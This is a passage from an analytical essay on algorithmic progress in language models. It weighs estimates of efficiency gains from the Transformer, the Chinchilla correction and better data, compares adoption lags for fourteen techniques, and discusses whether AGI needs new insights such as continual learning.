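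A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted this, because the data include models of different sizes from the same years, which should help to separate the two effects. But models got bigger over the years, so the effects are hard to separate in practice. Ho and colleagues tested versions of their formula with exponents that could change, and these predicted the data about as well as the version they chose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes that progress is the same at every scale, and leaves the alternative to future work.

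Gundlach and colleagues began their experiments with ablations, removing or reverting one component of a model to measure what it contributed. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Replacing the original position encoding with RoPE made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function made it 1.17 times as efficient. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than a 5 per cent difference.

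They also reverted four components together to get a network similar to the 2017 Transformer. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been about 3.5 times as efficient, but the measured gain was only 1.33. The measured gain was also smaller than the product when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of network that reads text token by token. The product was 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9.

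Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so anyone who measured the loss in performance would overestimate how much better modern engines are. Testing each technique alone can easily exaggerate its gain in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing a technique generally reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

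Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76 times, still far below 22,000 times.

### One new network and one correction

Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with scale by training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. The loss above its floor fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. These exponents imply that the modern Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows about sixfold with each hundredfold increase in its compute.

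They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a leading training run in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| **LSTM to Transformer** | 352 times | 72% |
| **Chinchilla correction** | 3.7 times | 16% |
| **Other improvements** | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Total** | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, together accounted for 88 per cent of the gain. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply, so two successive tenfold gains count as much as a single hundredfold gain.

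In their 2026 ICML abstract, Gundlach and colleagues report a total gain of 6,930 times, but the separate factors in the current paper multiply to roughly 3,360. That product is smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of about 6.5. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the gap.

The total relies on a very large extrapolation. Ho, who led the earlier estimate, points out in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The curves therefore have to hold over a further hundred-thousandfold increase in compute, and small errors matter a great deal over that range. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that changing the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction would put the total anywhere between 485 and 35,860 times, even if the curves still matched the measured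 loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on training LSTMs at different scales. Other evidence on the exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers, and a comparison of translation models, including some hybrids of the two, that found little difference.

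The finding that a few advances produced most of the gain seems more reliable than the estimate of the total gain, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of it in every sensitivity test.

Even a correct total wouldn't show how fast researchers are finding new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so against that baseline the rate of progress is zero.

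### What did the Chinchilla correction correct?

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOPs, so doubling the number of parameters means halving the amount of data.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the loss fell as models, datasets and compute grew. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they found that the loss was proportional to *N* to the power −0.076, where *N* is the model size, and to *D* to the power −0.095, where *D* is the dataset size. They concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than the amount of data.

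In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong and that training data should grow about as fast as the model. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and performed better.

In the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, the two rules diverge quickly as compute grows. For a hundredfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 29 times as large and the dataset 3.5 times as large, while the Chinchilla rule makes them 8 and 12.5 times as large. The resulting gain from the Chinchilla rule is only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴.

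*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces the mistake to three mundane causes: an error in counting the operations in the network's last layer, a poorly chosen warm-up (the period at the start of training when the steps are kept small), and too little tuning of the training settings. Pearce and Song found the counting error independently.

The correction is an increment by the definitions used here. A developer who adopts it changes the number of parameters and the amount of text, but keeps the same network design and training goal. It did lead developers to train smaller models on more data, but if that were enough to make it a conceptual insight, any change of settings that affects a model's size would be one too.

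The correction also took longer to find than you would expect for such a simple idea. Byrnes thinks this was partly because researchers needed many expensive training runs to notice the mistake. A shallow idea can take years to find if the evidence for it comes only from experiments that few people can afford.

Kaplan and colleagues' more basic finding, that loss falls predictably as compute grows, is more plausibly an insight. It gave developers a reason to build much larger models and spend far more on training. But knowing this doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, so the finding doesn't count as a compute-equivalent gain.

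### Do deeper ideas have gains that grow with scale?

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction both became more valuable as models grew, although only the Transformer is an insight. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted a wider set of techniques by this property in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call a technique compute-dependent if its main benefits appear only with a lot of compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale.

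The gains and the classification by scale in the table below come from Sanderson and colleagues. The last column is based on the definitions of insight and increment.

| Technique | Estimated gain | Dependent on compute? | Kind of idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transformer** | 20 to 50 times | Yes | Insight |
| **Mixture-of-experts** | 7 to 11 times | Yes | Borderline |
| **Sparse attention** | 4.8 to 7 times | Yes | Increment |
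| **Multi-query attention** | About 1 (but generates text up to 12 times as fast) | Yes | Increment |
| **RoPE** | 1.7 times | No | Increment |
| **Layer normalisation** | 1.67 times | No | Increment |
| **FlashAttention** | 1 (but runs 2 to 4 times as fast) | No | Increment |

The largest gains come from techniques whose benefits grow with compute, but such growth isn't a reliable sign of a deep idea. Multi-query attention and sparse attention are also in this group, and both are modifications of an existing component.

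The estimates of these gains are rough. For mixture-of-experts, the upper figure comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which used different chips and differed in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at no more than twofold. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7-fold at 10²² FLOPs and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain grew with compute. If that is right, treating mixture-of-experts as a fixed doubling understates its value in leading models.

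Sanderson and colleagues also tested five of the techniques on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and measured how quickly it reached the loss of an unmodified model. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient. Multi-query attention had a gain of 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one, while sparse attention went from 0.52 to 0.96. Both came close to having no effect in the larger model, but neither made training more efficient at either size.

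The gains from the supposedly compute-independent techniques also varied with model size. RoPE's gain fell from 1.87 in the smaller model to 1.35 in the larger, and layer normalisation's fell from 1.84 to 1.42. Combined with FlashAttention, their gain was 3.48 in the smaller model and only 1.80 in the larger. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if these gains kept shrinking, the techniques would add little to a leading model.

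Gains that grow with scale could also help explain adoption lags. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method may look modest or even harmful in small experiments and still be excellent in a large model. Researchers who can afford only small experiments would reject it, so even a simple idea might go unadopted for years because nobody had run a large enough test.

### How much came from better data?

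Gundlach and colleagues did not test better datasets, partly because losses on different datasets aren't directly comparable. But developers have put a lot of work into choosing, cleaning and creating training text.

An experiment published in September 2026 separated the effect of better data from the effects of other improvements. It used a publicly documented model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which covered the network design, optimizer and training settings, ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by software trained to recognise useful text.

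They trained models on different combinations of data and model recipes and compared them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data alone was worth 12.0 times as much compute, and better model recipes alone were worth 3.7 times as much. Together they were worth about 15 times as much over the six years, or about 1.57 times a year, which is much less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

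These results don't contradict the large share that Gundlach and colleagues assign to the Transformer. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs. It also gives less weight to techniques that only help large models, because its biggest training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of a leading run in 2023.

The experimenters acknowledged other limits. They tuned only one main training setting, the learning rate, and different test questions could have favoured different data. They didn't test training text written by other models or paid experts. They also suspected that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until not filtering worked better.

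Byrnes reaches a similar view of data from a different example. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, while Andrej Karpathy's nanochat cost $73 to train and matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into factors of about 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster code and 8 from better data. He says the division is a guess, but the saving would be hard to explain without a large contribution from data.

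Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers, can save even more compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. This figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, so distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an ability but doesn't show how to create it.

Most of these improvements are increments. Removing spam, finding better textbooks and paying experts to write examples improve the training data without changing the model's main design or purpose. These data improvements may have contributed more since 2019 than all the public changes to network design and training methods combined, at least in small models.

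### The case for many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements with an occasional larger one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he gives the example of the locomotive. Its speed and efficiency improved fairly smoothly from the early nineteenth century, and no single jump accounted for much of the total improvement.

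Hanson also uses citations as evidence. The most cited papers receive only a modest share of all citations, and the distribution looks much the same in every academic field. He therefore sees no reason to expect progress in AI to be unusually lumpy.

Citations are a weak measure of this because they show how many papers mention an idea, not how much it improves a system. A correction that produces an 18-fold gain in a leading model could receive fewer citations than a convenient piece of software. Hanson's comparison between fields would not reflect how much more the correction improved the model.

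His better argument is that big insights usually need many smaller ones to make them work. The Transformer fits this fairly well. Its advantage over LSTMs is largest in huge training runs, and developers needed years of improvements in software, training stability and data to make such runs possible. Without those improvements, much of the 352-fold gain would have remained theoretical.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a similar mixture in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes. He said that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes of 2 times, and occasionally of 10 times. If the gains multiply fully, it takes about thirteen 1.2-times improvements to match one 10-times improvement. Small improvements could therefore account for most of the progress, but only if there are very many of them and they overlap less than the ones Gundlach and colleagues tested.

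Amodei guessed that the total gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this includes some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its chips spend more time waiting for one another, and its engineers then restore the original efficiency. Someone could count the engineers' work as algorithmic progress and the new chips as more compute, although overall efficiency hasn't changed.

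Progress can also look smooth when most of it comes from a few ideas. In the example with exponents of 0.06 and 0.08, a single invention produces a gain that rises steadily from 10 to 1,000 as compute grows. Outside observers would see steady yearly improvement and might credit it to many small innovations. Hanson could therefore be right that progress looks smooth even if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gain in training efficiency came from one design.

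### What training efficiency leaves out

Even a perfect measure of training compute would cover only part of what has changed. Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five categories:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and better optimizers;
- methods that let models handle long texts, such as grouped-query attention;
- optimizations for particular chips and training arrangements, such as FlashAttention;
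- better training data, including data made by other models;
- changes that efficiency doesn't properly describe, such as learning from human preferences, reasoning at length and working with images.

Compute-equivalent gain works best as a measure of improvements to the core learning algorithm. It is harder to apply to improvements in handling long texts, because a model that can read a whole book can do tasks that a model limited to a page can't, even if both predict the next word equally well. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so their experiments could hardly show how much RoPE helps with long texts.

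Optimizations can save money without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention's compute-equivalent gain is 1, yet in Sanderson and colleagues' tests it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Other optimizations keep efficiency from falling as training runs use more chips. According to a commenter on Byrnes's post, PaLM's training run achieved 46 per cent of its chips' maximum speed in 2022, and Llama 3.1's achieved 38 to 43 per cent in 2024. The PaLM run used about 6,000 chips and the Llama run 16,000, so engineers had to deal with much more communication between chips to keep efficiency at about the same level.

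Stability matters for a similar reason. Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes to normalisation and to the schedule of training steps save little compute but make training more reliable. A technique that prevents a multimillion-dollar run from failing halfway through can be essential for a leading model, even if it is of almost no use in a three-million-parameter test.

New abilities are the hardest gains to measure as efficiency. If the old method's performance stops improving before it reaches the new method's level, no amount of compute will let it catch up, so the efficiency gain at that level is undefined. One commenter objected to Byrnes's last category, arguing that many of these changes can be measured as efficiency, since a small model trained to reason can match a much larger one that isn't. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was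 worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But reasoning models also cost more to run, which a figure for training compute doesn't include.

These omissions include insights as well as increments. Gundlach and colleagues did not measure learning from human preferences or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and chain-of-thought prompting involves no training. An accounting based on pretraining loss attributes none of the gains to these ideas, so it can't show that the Transformer was the only important insight.

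A large gain doesn't prove that an idea is deep. The Chinchilla correction saved more compute at 2023 scale than all the other measured changes to the Transformer combined, and it consisted of choosing a better ratio of training data to model size. Better data filtering can improve a model more than years of work on network design. The size of each gain depended on the quality of the idea, but also on how poor the earlier practice was and how much compute developers were using.

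Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may depend on finding new network designs, because the small improvements they measured add up to so little. This gives some support to the premise that AGI needs another insight, but not to the premise that insights are slow. The Transformer is the only clear insight among the largest measured gains, and GPT used it twelve months after it was published.

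## Across the dated record, which criterion goes with a longer lag?

Comparing many techniques can show whether a long lag goes with novelty, generality, the amount of redesign, missing complementary inputs or the size of the gain. The most useful starting point is Barnett's 2025 catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations.

### What the catalogue contains

Barnett started with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and worked back through their predecessors, LLaMA, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. An innovation qualified if the developers of these five models used it in pretraining, or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. Its citation count didn't matter. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the computation needed to train every model in the original paper and added up the estimates.

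| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | 8 | Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) |
| **Data and tokenization** | 4 | Removing duplicate lines from web text |
| **Efficiencies** | 7 | FlashAttention |
| **Scaling laws** | 2 | Chinchilla |
| **Scaling training** | 9 | Splitting a model across many chips |
| **Training** | 6 | AdamW |

Nine of the 36 techniques took what Barnett calls negligible computation to develop. Eight of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a short run is enough to check them. But one of the nine, a method for spreading training over thousands of chips, was still hard to try because it needed hardware more than 5,000 times as fast as the machine used for the original Transformer.

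For the other innovations, the computation used in the published experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computation per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled each year. Even so, Barnett finds that about half of the catalogue could have come from experiments that used no more computation than GPT-2's training run.

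By the definitions used here, the Transformer is the only clear insight among the 36 techniques in the catalogue, so a useful comparison must include techniques from outside it, such as learning from human preferences.

### Checking the dates

The catalogue's models weren't always the first to use a technique. One example is RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, so 1 and 7 become −1 and 1. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, here 5, so 1 and 7 become 0.2 and 1.4. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) reported similar accuracy with 7 to 64 per cent less running time.

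Twenty-six months passed between that paper and December 2021, when DeepMind used RMSNorm in Gopher, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Counting to the first LLaMA, in February 2023, would make the lag 40 months.

Google's T5 may have used RMSNorm even earlier. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) lists it among the models with RMSNorm, and the T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), came out in the same month as Zhang and Sennrich's. T5's developers could hardly have read about RMSNorm and then trained a large model within weeks, so they probably found the same simplification themselves. The idea seems to have been easy to reach, because *Transformers without Tears* (2019) describes a closely related method from about the same time.

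SwiGLU has a similar history. After attention, each Transformer layer puts every token's numbers, *x*, through a small network. The usual version multiplies *x* by a matrix, applies a simple function and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU uses three matrices:

output = (Swish(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*) *W*₂, where Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The symbol ⊗ means that numbers in the same position are multiplied together. Where Swish(*xW*) is close to zero, it shrinks the matching number in *xV* towards zero, so Swish(*xW*) acts as a gate on *xV*.

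Shazeer introduced SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* in February 2020. *Transformer models* lists it among the features of Google's PaLM, from April 2022, which makes the lag 26 months. LLaMA used it in 2023. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that Shazeer attributed SwiGLU's success to "divine benevolence" and that the reasons for it are still poorly understood. Developers can therefore adopt a technique before they understand why it works.

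Multi-token prediction is more recent. It scores a model on its predictions of several upcoming tokens, whereas ordinary pretraining scores only its prediction of the next one. Researchers at Meta described the method in April 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 used its own version eight months later. A closed laboratory may have used it sooner. Its experiments took more computation than those for any other innovation in the catalogue, and almost 10,000 times as much as the Transformer's. A technique may spread more easily when its experiments take little computation, but this one spread quickly without that advantage.

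The catalogue's starting dates also need checking, because Barnett lists the papers that developers cited, and these can be late versions of an idea. For mixture-of-experts, he lists a DeepSeek paper from January 2024, seven years after Shazeer and colleagues described the modern design. For 8-bit training, he lists three papers from 2022 and 2023, although IBM researchers had published a version in 2018. Lags calculated from the catalogue's dates would be much too short for both techniques.

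A second list has its own problems. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, identified 26 innovations used in the ten largest well-documented language models of the time. Their references date the 2017 paper on human preferences to 2023, presumably because it was later revised. Going by that date, OpenAI would have adopted the method before anyone published it. Cottier and colleagues also call their choices of innovations and origins "somewhat arbitrary".

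### Fourteen techniques

The table below combines the cases from earlier sections with the three new ones. The scores are illustrative. The author assigned them using the scoring guide, but not blind, and another rater would surely disagree with some of them. The table leaves out grouped-query attention and state-space models because they closely resemble multi-query attention and linear attention, and including them would count similar cases twice.

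| Technique | Published | Earliest documented use in a leading model | Lag (months) | Novelty | Generality | Redesign | Missing inputs | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain-of-thought prompting** | Jan 2022 | Existing models, Jan 2022 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Multi-token prediction** | Apr 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **FlashAttention** | May 2022 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
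| **Muon** | Oct 2024 | Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Transformer** | Jun 2017 | GPT, Jun 2018 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **RoPE** | Feb 2021 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **RMSNorm** | Oct 2019 | Gopher, Dec 2021 | 26 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **SwiGLU** | Feb 2020 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Multi-query attention** | Nov 2019 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
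| **Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** | Mar 2022 | o1, Sep 2024 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Mixture-of-experts** | Jan 2017 | Switch Transformer, Jan 2021 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Linear attention** | Jun 2020 | MiniMax-01, Jan 2025 | 55 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Human preferences** | Jun 2017 | InstructGPT, Mar 2022 | 57 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **8-bit training** | Dec 2018 | Inflection-2, Nov 2023 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

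Human preferences gets 0 for missing inputs because no one could have foreseen in 2017 that it would need a language model. Muon's low score for size of gain comes from its first public test. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) later supported that score, finding that Muon's advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4 times in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion.

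No technique in the table scores 2 for novelty, because each had a close precedent. The table lets us compare variants of known methods with new combinations of known parts, but it can't show how long an idea with no precedent would take. Someone who thinks AGI needs such an idea could reasonably object that the table contains no example.

### Which criterion fits the lags best?

One way to use the scores is to compare the median lag of the higher-scoring techniques with that of the lower-scoring ones. Another is to take the techniques two at a time and check whether the one with the higher score also has the longer lag. For example, 8-bit training was missing an input and had a lag of 59 months, while FlashAttention was missing none and had a lag of nine, so the missing-inputs criterion orders that pair correctly. Pairs with equal scores or equal lags don't count. A criterion unrelated to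 lag would order about half of the pairs correctly.

| Criterion | Median lag with higher scores (months) | Median lag with lower scores (months) | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing inputs** (1 against 0) | 48 | 12 | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| **Generality** (2 against 1) | 48 | 14 | 33 of 43 (77%) |
| **Redesign** (1 or 2 against 0) | 39 | 20 | 36 of 54 (67%) |
| **Size of gain** (2 against 0 or 1) | 29.5 | 20 | 32 of 55 (58%) |
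| **Novelty** (1 against 0) | 21 | 26 | 21 of 47 (45%) |

The missing-inputs criterion fits the lags best, and the novelty criterion fits them slightly worse than guessing would. Assigning the five scores of 1 for missing inputs to techniques at random would produce a fit this good only about once in 200 tries. But the rater knew the lags, which could have influenced the scores, so this result is not strong evidence.

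Techniques that needed redesign seem to have had longer lags mainly because they were often missing an input too. Among the nine techniques with no missing input, the median lag was 10.5 months for those that needed some redesign and 14 months for drop-in changes. For techniques that needed some redesign and were missing an input, the median was 51.5 months. Each of these groups has only four or five members, so the medians are very rough.

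The result for generality is probably misleading. Four of the five techniques that score highest for generality date from before 2020, when there were no large language models for them to improve. Researchers could test 8-bit training on images, and learning from human preferences on simulated robots, so they published both early. A technique that works only in large language models tends to appear once such models exist, so its lag is shorter.

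Whether insights have a longer lag than increments depends on how two borderline techniques are classified. Four techniques in the table count as insights: the Transformer, chain-of-thought prompting, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and learning from human preferences. Their median lag is 21 months. Eight are clearly increments, with a median of 20 months. The borderline techniques, mixture-of-experts and linear attention, both had long lags. If both count as insights, the median for insights rises to 39 months, which supports the claim that insights are slower. If both count as increments, the median for increments rises to 26 months, slightly longer than for insights.

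### How easily the numbers change

The figures for novelty are sensitive to a single score. 8-bit training gets 0 because it extends the existing practice of using fewer bits, but the IBM group also combined several tricks to stop rounding errors from building up, so another rater might give it 1. The novel techniques would then have the longer median lag, 30 months against 26, and novelty would be right for 59 per cent of the pairs instead of 45.

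Changing a single date can also change the result. If T5 counts as the first user of RMSNorm, RMSNorm's lag drops from 26 months to zero, and the median lag for techniques that score 0 on novelty falls to 20 months, just below the 21 months for the novel ones.

The missing-inputs criterion holds up better, but its result also depends on how lags and inputs are counted. If SwiGLU's lag starts with the 2016 paper that introduced the gating, SwiGLU took more than five years despite having no missing input, and the share of correctly ordered pairs falls to 80 per cent. If we set aside the three most debatable inputs, those for mixture-of-experts, linear attention and reinforcement learning, only two techniques have a missing input, and the share is 83 per cent.

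With hindsight, a rater could also say that learning from human preferences was missing a language model in 2017. The missing-inputs criterion would then order all 48 pairs correctly, but a perfect score that depends on hindsight is suspect.

The fourteen cases are also less independent than they seem. Shazeer wrote or co-wrote the papers that introduced the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, multi-query attention and SwiGLU. PaLM is the first leading model documented to use RoPE, SwiGLU and multi-query attention, so their lags of 14, 26 and 29 months differ only because they were published at different times. If Google had released the same model a year earlier, all three lags would have been a year shorter. Laboratories train a leading model only occasionally, so a finished technique may go unused until the next one.

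### Survivors and unfinished lags

The table includes only techniques that succeeded, meaning they reached a leading model, and the two published lists have the same restriction. Cottier and colleagues also left out innovations whose origin they couldn't determine, such as weight decay, which may have roots in a statistical method from the 1940s. Leaving out ideas with old and uncertain origins probably makes the lags look shorter.

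The table also doesn't yet include the slower techniques from recent years, which makes recent lags look shorter. The median lag is 38.5 months for the six techniques in the table from before 2020 and 11.5 months for the eight from 2020 onwards, but adoption may not have become three times as fast.

This can make adoption appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose that every idea takes between zero and ten years to reach a leading model, with all lags in that range equally likely, and that this never changes. By late 2026, the average lag would be 4.5 years for adopted ideas from late 2017 and 1.5 years for those from late 2023, only because the slower ideas would not have been adopted yet.

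Statisticians call such unfinished waits censored. The usual remedy is to include published ideas that nobody has adopted yet and record each lag as "at least" the time since publication. That requires a list of such ideas, and these lists are rare.

Ideas with benefits that are easy to measure are also more likely to appear in the record. If an idea made a model more dependable over months of use, there might be no standard test to show the improvement, so developers would have less reason to try it.

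### How many published changes fail?

The best historical evidence about unsuccessful techniques comes from Google. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) asked why developers still used something close to the original Transformer after more than three years of proposed improvements. They rebuilt dozens of the proposals in one code library and compared them with a 223-million-parameter Transformer, all trained with the same settings. They measured how well each version predicted text, then tested it on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

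Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Of the 51 variants tested, only 15 ended pretraining with a lower loss than the ordinary Transformer, some by a tiny margin. Five of the 15 were versions of the gated unit behind SwiGLU. RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts also did well. Most of the successful changes were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the code library used in the tests. More ambitious redesigns mostly did worse than the original.

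One possible explanation is that Narang and colleagues implemented some of the techniques incorrectly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the implementations, and all six who replied said they were correct. The shared settings may also have been unfair, so the researchers tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that runs the same layer repeatedly. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182.

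Their test may have helped the techniques that passed it get adopted. This independent comparison appeared a year after SwiGLU was published, and PaLM used SwiGLU 14 months later. Narang and Shazeer worked on both the comparison and PaLM, so they didn't have to rely on the original paper's claims. If the test did help, part of SwiGLU's lag was a wait for trustworthy evidence, which the table doesn't count as a missing input.

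Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer techniques and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, they tested 19 changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance.

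Six changes seemed to help, but with 19 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 62 per cent chance of at least one false success. After a correction for this, only the improvements from Softpick and HybridNorm remained. Softpick sets weak attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm combines two ways of placing normalisation. All three attempts to train HybridNorm with 3 billion parameters failed.

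The results were more encouraging for the larger models, where seven promising changes, including some that had failed the statistical correction, all beat the unmodified model by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But Zhao and colleagues trained that larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look good. Their baseline was also harder to beat than the 2021 baseline because it already included RoPE, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention.

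The measure of success also matters. One change replaced the standard attention weights with a simpler function. The model's loss rose by only 2.4 per cent, but its average test score fell by 16 points, so a laboratory that looked only at loss might have adopted the change.

A failed test doesn't prove that a technique is bad, since some gains appear only at scale. Zhao and colleagues say that some of the techniques that failed in their tests might work in larger models.

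Including these unsuccessful techniques could change the ranking of the criteria. Suppose the table also had two new designs for the whole network that needed no missing input and had already gone unadopted for longer than any of the fourteen lags. Redesign would then order 78 per cent of the pairs correctly, and missing inputs 75 per cent. Narang and colleagues tested several designs that might fit this description, including the Universal Transformer.

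Whether to add the unadopted designs depends on why they weren't adopted. The argument about AGI concerns an idea that eventually works, so a design that never works isn't evidence of how long a good one takes to be adopted. But failures and slow successes can look the same for years. At the end of 2023, linear attention had gone three and a half years without a documented use in a leading model, and a rater could easily have counted it as a failure.

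## Which ideas is AGI said to need, and of what kind are they?

People who say that AGI needs a new idea usually name a missing ability without saying which idea would supply it. They most often name learning on the job, learning from far fewer examples, and predicting the physical world well enough to plan in it. Each of these abilities could come from one new idea or from many small improvements.

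### Learning on the job

Continual learning would let a language model keep what it learns during use without losing what it learned before. A released model begins every conversation with the same skills, while a new employee usually keeps getting better at the job for months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that this is a main reason companies struggle to use language models the way they use staff. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes, which wouldn't teach anyone to play even if the notes were excellent.

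Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), took a similar view in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 conversation with Patel. He said that a human being isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old that could then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Continual learning is part of the goal for him, though a developer who wants a finished system that already knows every job might not need it.

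Continuing to train a released model on new material can damage its old skills, because training adjusts parameters that those skills also depend on. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, now known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tried to make such training more useful in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model reads a passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of things the passage implies. A short training run on this material changes the model's parameters, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to more correct answers.

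In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 32.7 per cent at the start, 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself, and 47.0 per cent after training on material the model had learned to write. But the model gradually forgot earlier passages when it studied several in a row, so the method improved learning without solving the problem from 1989.

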